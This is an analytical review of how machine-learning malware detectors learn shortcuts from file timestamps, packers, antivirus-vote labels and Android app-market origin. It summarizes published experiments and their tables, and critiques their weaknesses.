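- it was more than a day later than the first submission;
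- it was before 1995, or in 2030 or later;
- exactly the same value, to the second, occurred at least 1,000 times in the dataset.

The next table converts their published rates into shares of all files in each class. A file can appear in several rows. The first two columns cover the year of training data, and the last two cover the 12 weeks of test data that followed.

| Timestamp | Benign, training year | Malicious, training year | Benign, next 12 weeks | Malicious, next 12 weeks |
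| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obviously bad for any reason | 24% | 45% | 33% | 48% |
| Repeated at least 1,000 times | 10% | 39% | 17% | 42% |
| Before 1995 | 8% | 17% | 17% | 22% |
| Later than first submission | 12% | 6% | 13% | 7% |
| Zero | 5% | 5% | 14% | 11% |

Raff and Kapoor describe timestamp problems as about equally common in both classes. That is true of zeros in the training year, but the overall rates for the two classes differ by a factor of nearly two, mostly because of the repeated values. Timestamps from the future were almost twice as common in benign files, even though they sound like the clearest sign of tampering.

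Repetition is also the weakest reason to call a timestamp "obviously bad". If someone compiles a malware template once and generates thousands of variants from it, every variant may carry the template's true compile date. Joyce and colleagues removed near-identical files only within each week of collection, so a family that stayed active for months could contribute many such variants. Raff and Kapoor chose the threshold of 1,000 for this dataset and did not test others.

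They then removed the timestamp from the features and trained a model based on decision trees to predict whether it was obviously bad. The model did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 on the test data. This result is partly inflated, because the remaining features included the latest signing date and the signing date minus the compile date. For a signed file, subtracting the second from the first recovers the timestamp. Raff and Kapoor say they kept such features on purpose because these also carry other information.

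To see what the model used, they calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features. A positive value raises the log-odds that the timestamp is bad. They summed the values within each feature group and compared the averages for malicious and benign files. The header group contributed 0.66 more for malicious files, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.9. The differences were 0.57 for section features, 0.50 for imports and 0.26 for the Rich header. Signature features contributed 0.16 less for malicious files.

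Among individual features, the signing date minus the compile date had the largest difference, at −0.44, followed by the size of the debug directory, at −0.40. Both contributed more towards "bad" for benign files than for malicious ones. A likely reason for the debug directory result is reproducible building, in which compiling the same source code twice produces an identical file. The build tools can't write the current time into such a file, so they put another value in the timestamp field and add a marker to the debug directory. Raff and Kapoor mention reproducible builds as the usual explanation for strange dates in benign software, but they don't trace features to their causes. They suspect that the useful features are traces of tools and build environments, since nothing else in a program has to change when its timestamp does.

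These SHAP values explain a model that predicts bad timestamps, not a malware detector. Raff and Kapoor also compared them with the scores of the malware detectors released with EMBER2024. The correlations varied widely, and their range included zero for all but one group of features, which suggests that the timestamp model was not simply detecting malware. They did not retrain a detector without the timestamp, so how much the existing detectors rely on it remains unknown.

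In the table, a bad timestamp was 1.9 times as common in malware as in benign files during the training year, but only 1.5 times as common in the next 12 weeks. A zero was neutral in the first period and weak evidence of a benign file in the second. A detector that learned fixed weights from the first year would already have been overestimating the evidence for malware by that autumn.

A repeated timestamp is even weaker evidence where malware is rare. In EMBER2024, which has equal numbers of benign and malicious files, 79% of the training files with a repeated timestamp are malware. On a computer where one file in 101 is malicious, fewer than 4% of such files would be malware if repeated timestamps were as common within each class as they are in EMBER2024. The timestamp could still help in combination with other features, but a detector trained on the balanced data would have to correct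 for the lower share of malware.

### When a false timestamp is evidence

Some malware authors forge compile dates because a true date can reveal how long a group has been working on a program, or connect two programs from the same campaign. Raff and Kapoor list several espionage groups that falsified theirs, including Kimsuky, and one program, InvisiMole, whose developers set the field to zero. Deliberate forgery is related to malicious activity in the sense that Arp and colleagues require, because its purpose is to mislead investigators.

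However, a detector receives only the timestamp, without the purpose behind it, and the same value can have an innocent cause. Some companies build their software on a virtual machine that they restore from a saved copy before each build, so its clock may show the same old date every time. Even in malware, the date may be wrong by accident. The Delphi tools that produced the Misdat malware garbled its timestamps, and viruses that insert themselves into other programs sometimes overwrite the timestamp field.

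A bad timestamp is evidence of malice only to the extent that innocent causes are rarer among comparable files. A nonsensical date is expected in a file marked as a reproducible build, so an analyst learns almost nothing from it. Forgery is a much better explanation when the file lacks that marker and its Rich header lists a linker released five years after the supposed compile date. Even then, the analyst would want to know how often restored virtual machines and other build tools produce the same contradiction.

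A skilled attacker would also avoid dates like 1970 or 2040 when forging a timestamp. If the attacker picks a Tuesday three months before the attack, none of Raff and Kapoor's conditions will flag the date. A detector that treats plausible dates as a sign of harmless software will then rate the file as less likely to be malicious.

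## Do malware detectors mistake packing for malice?

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores it when the file runs. Software companies use packers to shorten downloads and protect their code from copying, and malware authors use them to hide from scanners. A detector that examines a packed file without running it mostly receives the packer's output. If nearly all the packed files in its training data are malware, the detector can score well just by recognising packers.

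### What a packer changes

Compressed and encrypted bytes look random. Analysts measure this with entropy, which for one section of a file is

H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of the section's bytes that have the value b. The entropy is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. A section that is half zeros, with the other 255 values equally common in the rest, scores about 5. An encrypted section scores close to 8.

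Packing also hides the program's instructions, so a disassembler finds little besides the unpacking routine. Text inside the packed sections becomes unreadable. The import table usually shrinks, because the unpacking routine can look up most system functions at run time. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) point out in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* that UPX, a popular free packer, keeps one import from each library the original program used. Many packers also leave the Rich header in place.

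None of these changes shows that a program is harmful. In samples that a security company collected from its customers over about three years, 75% of the malware and up to 50% of the benign files were packed. At those rates, learning that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malware by only 1.5. But in a dataset whose benign files are all unpacked, every packed file is malware.

Aghakhani and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on static malware detection and found that ten did not mention packing and ten used only unpacked programs. Seven others claimed good results on both packed and unpacked files but did not discuss whether packing was unevenly distributed in their data. The last three studied packed files but used only a few packers to create packed benign examples. Labels can add to the problem because antivirus products raise more false alarms on packed benign files, as Raff and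 Nicholas note in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020).

### Packing the test files

*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether packing alone changes how detectors classify a file. The researchers trained a byte n-gram model and MalConv on about 2 million files, roughly half of them malicious. They then scanned about 80,000 other files, packed them with UPX and scanned them again. UPX does not change what a program does, so the labels remained correct. They also tested four antivirus products that were not marketed as mainly based on machine learning.

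| Detector | Recall, original files | Recall, packed files | False-positive rate, original files | False-positive rate, packed files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

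Packing roughly tripled the false-positive rates of the two trained models. Three of the four antivirus products instead missed more malware, probably because packing hid the byte patterns they searched for. The fourth can apparently unpack UPX files.

Fleshman and colleagues attribute the models' false alarms to the training data, in which most of the packed files were malware. But neither model classified files by packing alone. A model that did would have flagged every packed file, whereas these two flagged less than a third of the packed benign files and caught slightly less malware than before.

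The experiment also doesn't show how packing raised the scores. Traces of UPX may have raised them, or packing may have hidden the readable text and code that had marked these files as benign. UPX was also a fairly mild choice, because some packers are more closely associated with malware. When Aghakhani and colleagues later searched their collection for traces of known packers, they found UPX in 1,025 benign and 2,187 malicious files, and dxpack in 2,293 malicious files and no benign ones.

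### Varying the packed share in training

Aghakhani and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their main collection held 50,724 Windows programs from 2017: 4,396 unpacked benign, 12,647 packed benign and 33,681 packed malicious files. To identify packed files, they ran each program in a sandbox to see whether it unpacked itself, and also used a second dynamic tool and packer signatures. They then packed the same programs with nine real packers to make a laboratory collection in which they knew the packer of every file. For their main results, they used 56,543 features to train a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

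A detector trained only on unpacked benign files and packed malware did well on new files of the same two kinds, with a false-positive rate of 2.64%. The rate was 23.40% on packed benign files.

On the laboratory files, a detector trained with no packed benign files flagged 99.76% of the packed benign test files as malicious. When all the benign training files were packed, the figure fell to 16.03%. The 99.76% rate is probably so much higher than the 23% for the original collection because of the choice of packers. The benign and malicious laboratory files had gone through the same nine packers, while 13 packers in the original collection appeared only in malware.

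A detector can also learn which packers malware authors prefer. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on benign files packed with four packers and malware packed with five others, then tested it with the packers swapped. They did this for every possible split of the nine packers, and accuracy never exceeded 12.57%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. All the training files were packed, so the detector could not have relied on whether a file was packed.

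*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) provides some evidence against a strong effect. If static detectors relied heavily on packing, they should recognise malware families more accurately when more of the family's samples are packed. But the correlation between the share of packed samples in a family and the accuracy of classifying its samples as benign or malicious was only 0.015. This comparison covers malware, while the false alarms in the other experiments occurred on benign files.

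### What the features still carried

Even when every file is packed, the files can retain information that helps a static detector distinguish malicious files from benign ones. Aghakhani and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector on the output of each packer, and the false-positive rates ranged from 3.54% for Petite to 9.93% for PECompact.

They then trained classifiers on one group of features at a time. Section features and header features each gave over 90% accuracy for every packer. The Rich header alone gave 89.03% for Themida, which leaves that header in place, and imports alone gave 89.11% for UPX. Instruction sequences were no better than guessing for Obsidium, tElock and Themida, but reached 89.01% for Petite.

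The information that survived packing often had little to do with behaviour. For eight of the nine packers, the most important header feature was the declared size of the initialised data. Malware had larger values than benign files when packed with Themida, but smaller ones when packed with Petite. Another strong clue was the header of a CAB archive, a Microsoft format for compressed files, inside a program's resources. It occurred in 6,717 benign and 1,269 malicious files in the original collection, and most packers left it readable.

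Aghakhani and colleagues also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program and attaches it to a standard loader. A detector trained on its output still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the benign programs in the collection were larger. Removing file size and file entropy from the features lowered accuracy to 56.85%. The remaining advantage arose because the collection held more malware than benign programs, so the selection of byte sequences and strings favoured those found in malware. When these features were selected again using balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%.

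### Six training mixes

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used the same 50,724 files to find out which features a detector relies on as the share of packed benign files grows. They built six training mixes of 8,792 files, half of them packed malware.

| Packed share of benign files | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malware | Share of packed files that are malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
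| 0% | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | 100% |
| 20% | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | 83% |
| 40% | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | 71% |
| 60% | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | 63% |
| 80% | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | 56% |
| 100% | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | 50% |

For each mix, they trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on different samples. They then applied Trustee, a tool that builds a small decision tree to copy a model's outputs, and ranked the features by their importance in the tree. They looked up the top-ranked features in actual files and, with help from security experts, judged whether each reflected the program's behaviour.

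With no packed benign files, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV", with importance scores between 0.43 and 0.53. Nobody wrote this text. Its four bytes are machine instructions that push values onto the stack, and the program that extracts readable strings interprets them as letters. Mohammed and Zhang traced the sequence to Microsoft's compiler. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, since packing hides the code. (The paper's text says at least 3,350 benign files, but its table gives 3,018 for every run in which the string appears.)

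The rule "no QQSV means malware" would classify about 80% of these files correctly. TabNet's accuracy was above 90%, so it must have used other features too. Maximum section entropy, the most direct sign of packing, ranked third in two runs. The network therefore seems to have recognised unpacked benign files mainly by features that packing would have hidden.

Once 20% of the benign files were packed, byte sequences from digital certificates became the top features. One of these sequences encodes the country field with the value "US". Certificates remained the main source of top features in all the other mixes, including the one with only packed files. Text fragments, such as parts of function names and installer messages, often came second.

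The published counts may explain why certificates replaced QQSV. In the mix with 40% packed benign files, one certificate sequence occurred in 61% of the unpacked benign files, 67% of the packed benign files and 4% of the malware. Publishers normally sign a program after packing it, so the packer does not hide the signature. A rule using this sequence would be right about 80% of the time there. In the mix without packed benign files, it would have been right about 79% of the time, nearly as often as the QQSV rule, if 61% of the benign files also carried the sequence. The certificate shortcut was therefore probably available from the start, and adding packed benign files only made its closest alternative, the QQSV rule, unreliable.

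### Weak points in the 2026 results

None of the six mixes contains unpacked malware, so although packing becomes weaker evidence of malice down the table, any unpacked file is still benign. The experiments therefore can't show whether a detector would miss unpacked malware. Mohammed and Zhang inherited this gap from Aghakhani and colleagues, who had discarded 5,752 apparently unpacked malicious files. They had good reason to, since they examined 20 of the files by hand and found unpacking code in 18.

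The five runs are also less independent than they appear. Mohammed and Zhang wanted to minimize overlap between samples, but the mix without packed benign files needs every unpacked benign file in the collection. All five runs therefore shared the same benign half, so the count of 3,018 never changes.

Mohammed and Zhang say that 85–90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour, but this figure depends on their manual labels. They treated QQSV, a run of four push instructions, as a compiler trace, yet counted other short instruction sequences, such as push, jump, push, push, as signs of behaviour. The compiler could have produced either kind. They also do not explain what the feature "similarity" measures, though it ranked second in three runs of the mix without packed benign files.

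The certificate label is the most debatable. A valid signature identifies a publisher, and malware authors may struggle to obtain one, so it can be real evidence about a file's origin. Under Arp and colleagues' rule, a tool that estimates risk could use it. But a byte sequence only shows that the file contains something that looks like part of a certificate, not that the signature is valid or that the certificate belongs to an honest publisher. Aghakhani and colleagues name Stuxnet, Flame and LockerGoga as malware that got past defences with valid signatures.

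To check whether another algorithm would use the same features, Mohammed and Zhang trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, on the same mixes. For the mix without packed benign files, the top five features and their importance scores are identical to TabNet's to three decimal places. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to agree that closely, so the XGBoost row is probably a copying error and can't count as independent confirmation of the QQSV result. In the mixes with 40% and 80% packed benign files, the two algorithms' scores differ and certificate sequences still rank first, so the certificate result is better supported than the QQSV result.

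The test on the EMBER benchmark is harder to interpret. Mohammed and Zhang trained XGBoost three times, and in two runs Trustee gave a single feature an importance of 1.0. That feature was a measure of byte entropy in one run and the import of GetDC, a Windows graphics function, in the other. In the third run, a feature based on web addresses scored 0.77. They conclude that the detector depends almost entirely on one feature at a time. But an importance of 1.0 means only that the surrogate tree used no other feature. XGBoost was over 95% accurate, so a tree that used only the GetDC import was probably a poor copy of it. Mohammed and Zhang report no fidelity for the EMBER trees, so these results don't establish what the detector used.

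### What balancing achieves

Balancing can remove the advantage of the rule "packed means malicious", which helps anyone who publishes packed software. In the laboratory experiment, it prevented about five out of six false alarms on packed benign files. But when Aghakhani and colleagues replaced all the unpacked benign files in their original collection, the false-positive rate on unpacked files rose from 3.18% to 16.24%.

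The benefit may not extend to packers that are missing from the training data. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of benign and malicious files packed with eight packers, then tested it on files packed with a ninth. The false-positive rate was 5.16% when they withheld Petite, but 83.06% when they withheld kkrunchy, which removes the version information that the detector had learned to use. A detector trained on files from all nine laboratory packers missed 41.84% of the packed malware in the original collection. This matters because many malware authors write their own packers.

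Balancing packing between the classes also leaves their other differences in place, and an attacker can exploit them. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on packed benign and malicious files, with the same distribution of packers in both classes, and it caught 2,494 malicious programs in the test. They then inserted byte sequences and strings typical of benign files into those programs without changing their behaviour, and 2,483 escaped detection. They also report that other researchers fooled Cylance's commercial detector by adding strings from an online game to known malware.

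## Do malware detectors learn to imitate antivirus products?

A malware detector's answer counts as correct if it matches the label in the dataset. In most large malware datasets, the labels come from antivirus products, and nobody has analysed what each file does. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) notes that detectors commonly inherit such labels even though antivirus engines and trained models separate benign from malicious files differently. If many engines make the same mistake, a model trained on their verdicts learns it as part of what "malicious" means.

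### From scan reports to labels

Most researchers get antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 engines. The service does not combine the results into one label, so researchers need their own rule for doing so. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 used a threshold, calling a file malicious if at least a certain number or share of engines flagged it. Fifty papers set the threshold at a single engine. Nearly all the papers relied on one scan of each file.

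EMBER2024 uses a stricter procedure. Joyce and colleagues built it in these steps:

1. On each day from September 2023 to December 2024, they picked files that someone had just submitted to VirusTotal for the first time, and retrieved the first verdicts within 24 hours.
2. At least 90 days after submission, they retrieved the verdicts again. They made sure that every apparently benign file had gone through a new scan at least 30 days after submission.
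3. They labelled a file benign if no engine flagged it in the latest scan, and malicious if at least five engines without known ties did. Two engines have a known tie if, for example, one company owns both or one licenses the other's technology.
4. They discarded the files in between.

The delay gives the engines time to start detecting new malware, and the gap between zero and five detections keeps one engine's false alarm from getting a benign file labeled malicious.

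### What a model trained on these labels estimates

Let x be the features of a file, let H be 1 if the file is harmful and 0 if not, and let V be the number of unrelated engines that flag it in the final scan. Users of a detector want to know

P(H = 1 | x).

A model that outputs probabilities, trained on enough data with the usual methods, approaches the probability of the label it was given. Under the EMBER2024 rule, that is

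P(V ≥ 5 | x, and V = 0 or V ≥ 5).

H does not appear in the second expression. The two probabilities are equal if the engines are always right about the files that remain in the dataset. If they are sometimes wrong, the connection between the two depends on the kind of error. Write p for the probability that a remaining file with features x is harmful, and q for the probability that its label is "malicious". Then

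q = p × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − p) × false-flag rate.

If each error rate is the same for every kind of file, and the two add up to less than 1, then q rises whenever p rises. The model's probabilities are wrong, but it still ranks files in the right order. Random mistakes by the engines therefore do limited damage, and a model can even be more accurate than its own labels. The ranking breaks down when the error rates depend on x.

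Suppose, as an invented example, that the engines are right about all unpacked files but flag everything that comes out of one particular packer.

| Files | Number | Harmful? | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpacked | 5,000 | No | Benign |
| Unpacked | 3,000 | Yes | Malicious |
| Packed | 400 | No | Malicious |
| Packed | 1,600 | Yes | Malicious |

A model that learns these labels perfectly has an F1 of 1 and no false alarms when scored against the test set's labels, but it flags all 400 harmless packed files, which are 7.4% of the harmless files. A packed file's chance of being labeled harmful (q) is 1, but its chance of being harmful (p) is only 0.8. The model would therefore rank it above an unpacked file with a 90% chance of being harmful.

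A second model that correctly classifies the 400 harmless files would do worse on this benchmark. Its recall would be 92%, because the test would count those 400 correct answers as missed malware. Testing on data from another source exposes the shortcuts in the earlier sections, but it can miss this one if the same engines label the new files, because the new labels repeat the old error.

### How often engines err together

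The example assumes that many engines make the same mistake about packed files. To find out how engines treat such files, Zhu and colleagues needed programs they knew to be malicious or benign without relying on any engine's label. They disguised four known ransomware programs with the protection tool CodeVirtualizer and with Themida, one of the packers from the laboratory experiments on packing. They ran each of the resulting 120 malicious files to confirm that the ransomware still worked. They disguised two harmless programs in the same way to get 80 benign files, and compiled another 156 benign programs without disguising them.

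The engines raised almost no false alarms on the undisguised benign files, but about three quarters of the 65 engines flagged at least one disguised benign file, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. If 16 engines each flag 70% of a set of files, at least 60% of those files have five or more flags, so a threshold of five would have labelled most of these harmless files malicious. To get a precision above 95% on the disguised files, Zhu and colleagues had to set the threshold between 45 and 55 engines, which caught only about half of the ransomware. Engines with a good reputation were not reliably better. Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec were among those that flagged most of the disguised files, harmful or not, while Kaspersky and the less well-known Jiangmin and Zillya did well.

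Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these test sets are small and narrow. The 80 benign files come from only two programs, so they show that many engines can be wrong about the same harmless file, but not how often this happens to packed software in general.

A threshold of five engines is convincing only if they reach their verdicts independently. If 70 engines each wrongly flag 1% of benign files and their errors are independent, about 1 benign file in 1,400 collects five or more flags. If six of the engines always give the same answer, the rate is at least 1 in 100.

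Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose verdicts closely matched. They had 65 engines scan 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year and compared the verdicts day by day. Six engines, including BitDefender, ESET-NOD32 and GData, had nearly identical histories on 98% of the files. Two accurate engines would also agree on most files, so simultaneous changes in verdict are stronger evidence that the engines are linked. In one example from this group, the engines' verdicts flipped back and forth on the same days.

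Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) list licensing, common ownership and the copying of other products' results as the main reasons for such agreement between engines. Their tool, *ClarAVy*, which derives malware family names from scan reports, counts related engines as one vote. EMBER2024's rule of "no known ties" has the same purpose but can't cover unknown ties. Another of the groups consisted of Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines, which belonged to three separate companies. Zhu and colleagues point out that engines may also agree because they react to the same outside blacklists.

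The engines on VirusTotal can also differ from the products that people install. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 of them with their desktop versions and found that the desktop versions mostly raised fewer false alarms but missed more malware. For Android apps, the VirusTotal engine can be the one that misses more. Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) found in *Maat* that VirusTotal was running a version of BitDefender made for old Windows systems, which detected none of ten malicious apps, while the version from Google Play detected seven. A detector trained on VirusTotal labels therefore learns from the settings that vendors chose for VirusTotal, some of which are unsuitable.

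### Do trained detectors inherit the errors?

Salem and colleagues found one case in which a detector clearly imitated antivirus products. Their detector compared new apps with a set of reference apps believed to be benign, and it classified a loan calculator as benign because the app was nearly identical to one in the set. Both apps came from a public dataset whose labels relied on VirusTotal reports from 2013, when 14 engines flagged the calculator and none flagged the reference app. When Salem and colleagues requested new scans in 2018, 17 engines flagged each app, because the supposedly benign one was another version of the same adware. The detector had matched the apps correctly but misclassified the calculator because the reference app's label was outdated.

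In a broader experiment, Salem and colleagues labelled 6,172 Android apps under different rules on ten dates in 2019 and trained a detector on each set of labels. The detector copied the design of Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector, and the apps' features stayed the same throughout. They tested the trained detectors on apps they had analysed and labelled by hand. The table covers the older of their two test sets, with 24 malicious and 76 benign apps. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than guessing.

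| Rule for calling a training app malicious | Lowest score | Highest score | Average over ten dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One or more engines | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Four or more engines | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Threshold that worked best on a collection of older apps | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Threshold that best matched the hand labels on each date | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

With a fixed threshold of four engines, the score rose from 0.22 on 19 July to 0.43 on 16 August, although only the engines' verdicts on the training apps had changed. The third rule required flags from 10 to 13 engines, which new malware rarely gets, so the detector was probably trained on hardly any malicious examples. The fourth rule scored highest, but nobody could use it in practice because it requires the hand labels of the test apps. With only 24 malicious apps, a few changed predictions move these scores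 a lot, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the small ones.

Maat, the paper's proposed method, replaces the threshold with a random forest that receives every engine's verdict and learns which engines are reliable. On average, it led to better detectors than even the fourth rule. But Maat itself had to be trained on labelled apps, and those labels also came partly from antivirus engines. It could also learn shortcuts. One version labelled new apps malicious when the report lacked a verdict from an engine named Babable, a criterion that Salem and colleagues admit makes no sense.

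In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 "challenge" files that no antivirus engine flagged at first but that later collected enough flags to count as malicious. The benchmark's detector ranked a random challenge file above a random benign file 95.4% of the time, which it could not have done by only reproducing the engines' first verdicts. The figure was 99.7% for ordinary test malware, so the detector got the order wrong about 15 times as often for files the engines had initially missed.

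This result can support either side. The detector did much better than the engines' first verdicts, but it also did worse on the files that the engines had trouble with. Those files may be harder for any method. The detector may also have had help from near-duplicates of the challenge files in the training data of other weeks. The comparison also treats later engine verdicts as the truth. Salem and colleagues describe a ransomware app, made by one of their students, that every engine had passed as harmless for more than two years. Under the EMBER2024 rule, such a file would be labeled benign, and detecting it would count as a false alarm.

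There is direct evidence that engines share errors about disguised software, and that changing the engine-based labels changes the detector. But it is still only an inference that detectors trained on large benchmarks flag harmless packed files because the engines did. The false alarms in the packing experiments fit this explanation, but a shortage of packed benign files in the training data would also produce them. A decisive test would take files on which the engines and human experts disagree, and check whether the detector's predictions match the engines' verdicts or the experts' labels. Salem and colleagues had engine verdicts, expert labels and predictions for 200 apps, but an overall score cannot show whether a detector made the same mistakes as the engines. *AndroTruth* (2025) comes close to this test for a related task, classifying Android malware into families. It compares classifiers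 trained on family names from expert reports with classifiers trained on names from VirusTotal.

### Why leaving out uncertain files raises the score

The engines disagree about files with one to four flags. Raff and Nicholas describe these files as a mixture of harmless programs that look suspicious and malware that is hard to detect. Both are also hard for a trained model to classify, so a benchmark that excludes them is easier than the detector's actual task.

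Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of the 900 files with clear labels in a hypothetical set of 1,000, but only 70% of the other 100. A test on only the clearly labeled files would give a published accuracy of 99%, but the accuracy on all 1,000 is 96.1%, so the true error rate is almost four times the published one. In EMBER2024, every benign test file had zero antivirus flags in its last scan. Joyce and colleagues report that their detector catches 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, but that rate excludes harmless programs that two or three engines flag.

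Older labeling rules excluded more files. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) labeled a file benign if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least 30% of about 55 engines did, which excluded most files with between 1 and 16 flags. It reported that McAfee, Symantec and Kaspersky together detected 98% of the malware, but acknowledges that newer malware flagged by less than 30% of the engines would be missing from this figure. Majority votes have a similar effect when researchers use them to assign malware to families, and *MOTIF* (2021) warns that the files on which most engines agree are probably the easiest to classify.

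Dropping uncertain files from the training data makes sense because their labels are often wrong. Raff and Nicholas object that this removes examples near the border between the two classes, where the model most needs them. Dropping uncertain files from the test data is harder to justify, but keeping them requires a source of labels other than the engines' votes.

### Why researchers keep using antivirus labels

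Manual analysis is far too slow for datasets of millions of files. Raff and Nicholas cite an estimate that an expert needs about ten hours to characterise one malicious file. At that rate, EMBER2024's 3.2 million files would take about 16,000 years of full-time work. As of 2020, they knew of no public collection larger than 85 samples in which experts had assigned every file to a malware family.

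The engines' combined verdict is also often right. On the undisguised benign programs and the disguised ransomware, Zhu and colleagues found that any threshold from 2 to 15 engines gave a good balance between precision and recall. Thresholds also remove much of the instability in the engines' verdicts. Over a year of daily scans, the engines changed their verdicts 2.6 million times, and about two thirds of these changes were short-lived glitches. Raising the threshold from one engine to two reduced the share of files whose label changed at least once during the year from 41.6% to 3.1%.

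Waiting before collecting the engines' verdicts also helps, up to a point. The engines caught more of the disguised ransomware after three months than on the first day. But Zhu and colleagues found that individual engines kept changing their verdicts even after a year, and Raff and Nicholas report that engines eventually stop detecting some old malware. Zhu and colleagues also stress that a stable label can be wrong. For example, a harmless file can keep a malicious label if five engines flag its packer on every scan.

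The time manual analysis takes is a better reason to use antivirus labels for training data than for test data. A model needs hundreds of thousands of training examples and can tolerate some scattered errors in them. At ten hours a file, one analyst could check a test set of 200 files in about a year, and a small team could do it in a few months.

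## What do Android malware detectors learn about an app's market and age?

Android researchers also take most of their labels from antivirus engines, but unlike Windows researchers, they have a huge public archive that records where each app came from and roughly when. Anyone can use it to check a dataset's benign and malicious apps, which often come from different markets or different years.

### How an Android dataset comes together

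AndroZoo is an archive of apps from Google Play, several Chinese app markets and other sources. It records how many VirusTotal engines flag each app, and researchers usually use that number to choose their benign apps and malware.

This procedure unintentionally separates the classes by market. Arp and colleagues found that about 80% of apps drawn from AndroZoo without restriction come from Google Play, while about 70% of apps with at least 10 detections come from Chinese markets. They found a similar imbalance in the DREBIN dataset, which many later papers reuse and whose malware dates from 2010 to 2012.

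*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of apps from each market, by class, for AndroZoo and two research datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent. The last two columns below show how well a rule would do if it called an app malicious whenever AndroZoo had not found it in Google Play.

| Dataset | Benign apps found in Google Play | Malware found in Google Play | Recall of the rule | False-positive rate of the rule |
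| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AndroZoo | 94.9% | 29.5% | 70.5% | 5.1% |
| APIGraph | 99.99% | 10.1% | 89.9% | 0.01% |
| Transcendent | 95.3% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 4.7% |

The rule would score about as well as a real detector on APIGraph without examining any apps. Detectors don't receive the market's name, so they can exploit this difference only if the apps themselves contain traces of their market. The published scores are consistent with detectors doing this. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on apps from 2014 to 2018 in APIGraph and Transcendent, and all five did better on APIGraph. But the datasets also differ in other ways. For example, APIGraph counts an app as malware only if 15 engines flag it, while Transcendent requires four.

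One of the five detectors was DREBIN, a 2014 design that gave its name to the dataset and that most of the studies below also test. It extracts eight sets of features without running the app. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app needs, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages it responds to, such as the announcement that the phone has started up. The other four come from the compiled code: calls to restricted system functions, calls to functions that the designers consider suspicious, the permissions the code actually uses, and network addresses. Every distinct name or address becomes a yes/no feature, and a linear model gives each one a weight:

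score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the app contains feature i and 0 if it doesn't. Attribution is easy with such a model, because a feature that is present contributes exactly its weight.

DREBIN handles a permission to send text messages in the same way as a store's address or the name of an advertising component. The permission indicates something the app can do, while the other two mostly indicate who built the app, for which market, and when.

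### Malware from another market

Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps to each, taking them from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina for one dataset and from Google Play for the other. At least 10 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious app. The researchers then trained linear models on each dataset, using either DREBIN's features or opcode sequences, which are short runs of instructions from the compiled code.

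| | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | Opcode sequences, Chinese malware | Opcode sequences, Google Play malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |

DREBIN missed about four times as many malicious apps with the Google Play malware as with the Chinese malware. The benign apps were the same in both cases, but the precision figures imply that false alarms also rose, from about 32 to about 64 per 10,000 benign apps. Accuracy barely changed because ten out of eleven apps were benign.

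In the dataset with Chinese malware, the address play.google.com strongly marked apps as benign, presumably because apps sold through Google Play often link to their own page there. This is good evidence that the detector had learned to recognise the market, but losing that shortcut may not explain the whole drop in recall.

Google checks apps before admitting them to Google Play, so malware found there may look more like ordinary software than malware from a market with weaker checks. Even a detector that uses no shortcuts could therefore miss more of it. Arp and colleagues also trained a new model for each dataset, so their table compares two tasks and does not show one model failing when the market changes. The model based on opcode sequences lost more recall than DREBIN, even though its input contained no web addresses. It may have used other traces of the market, or the Google Play malware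 may have been harder to detect.

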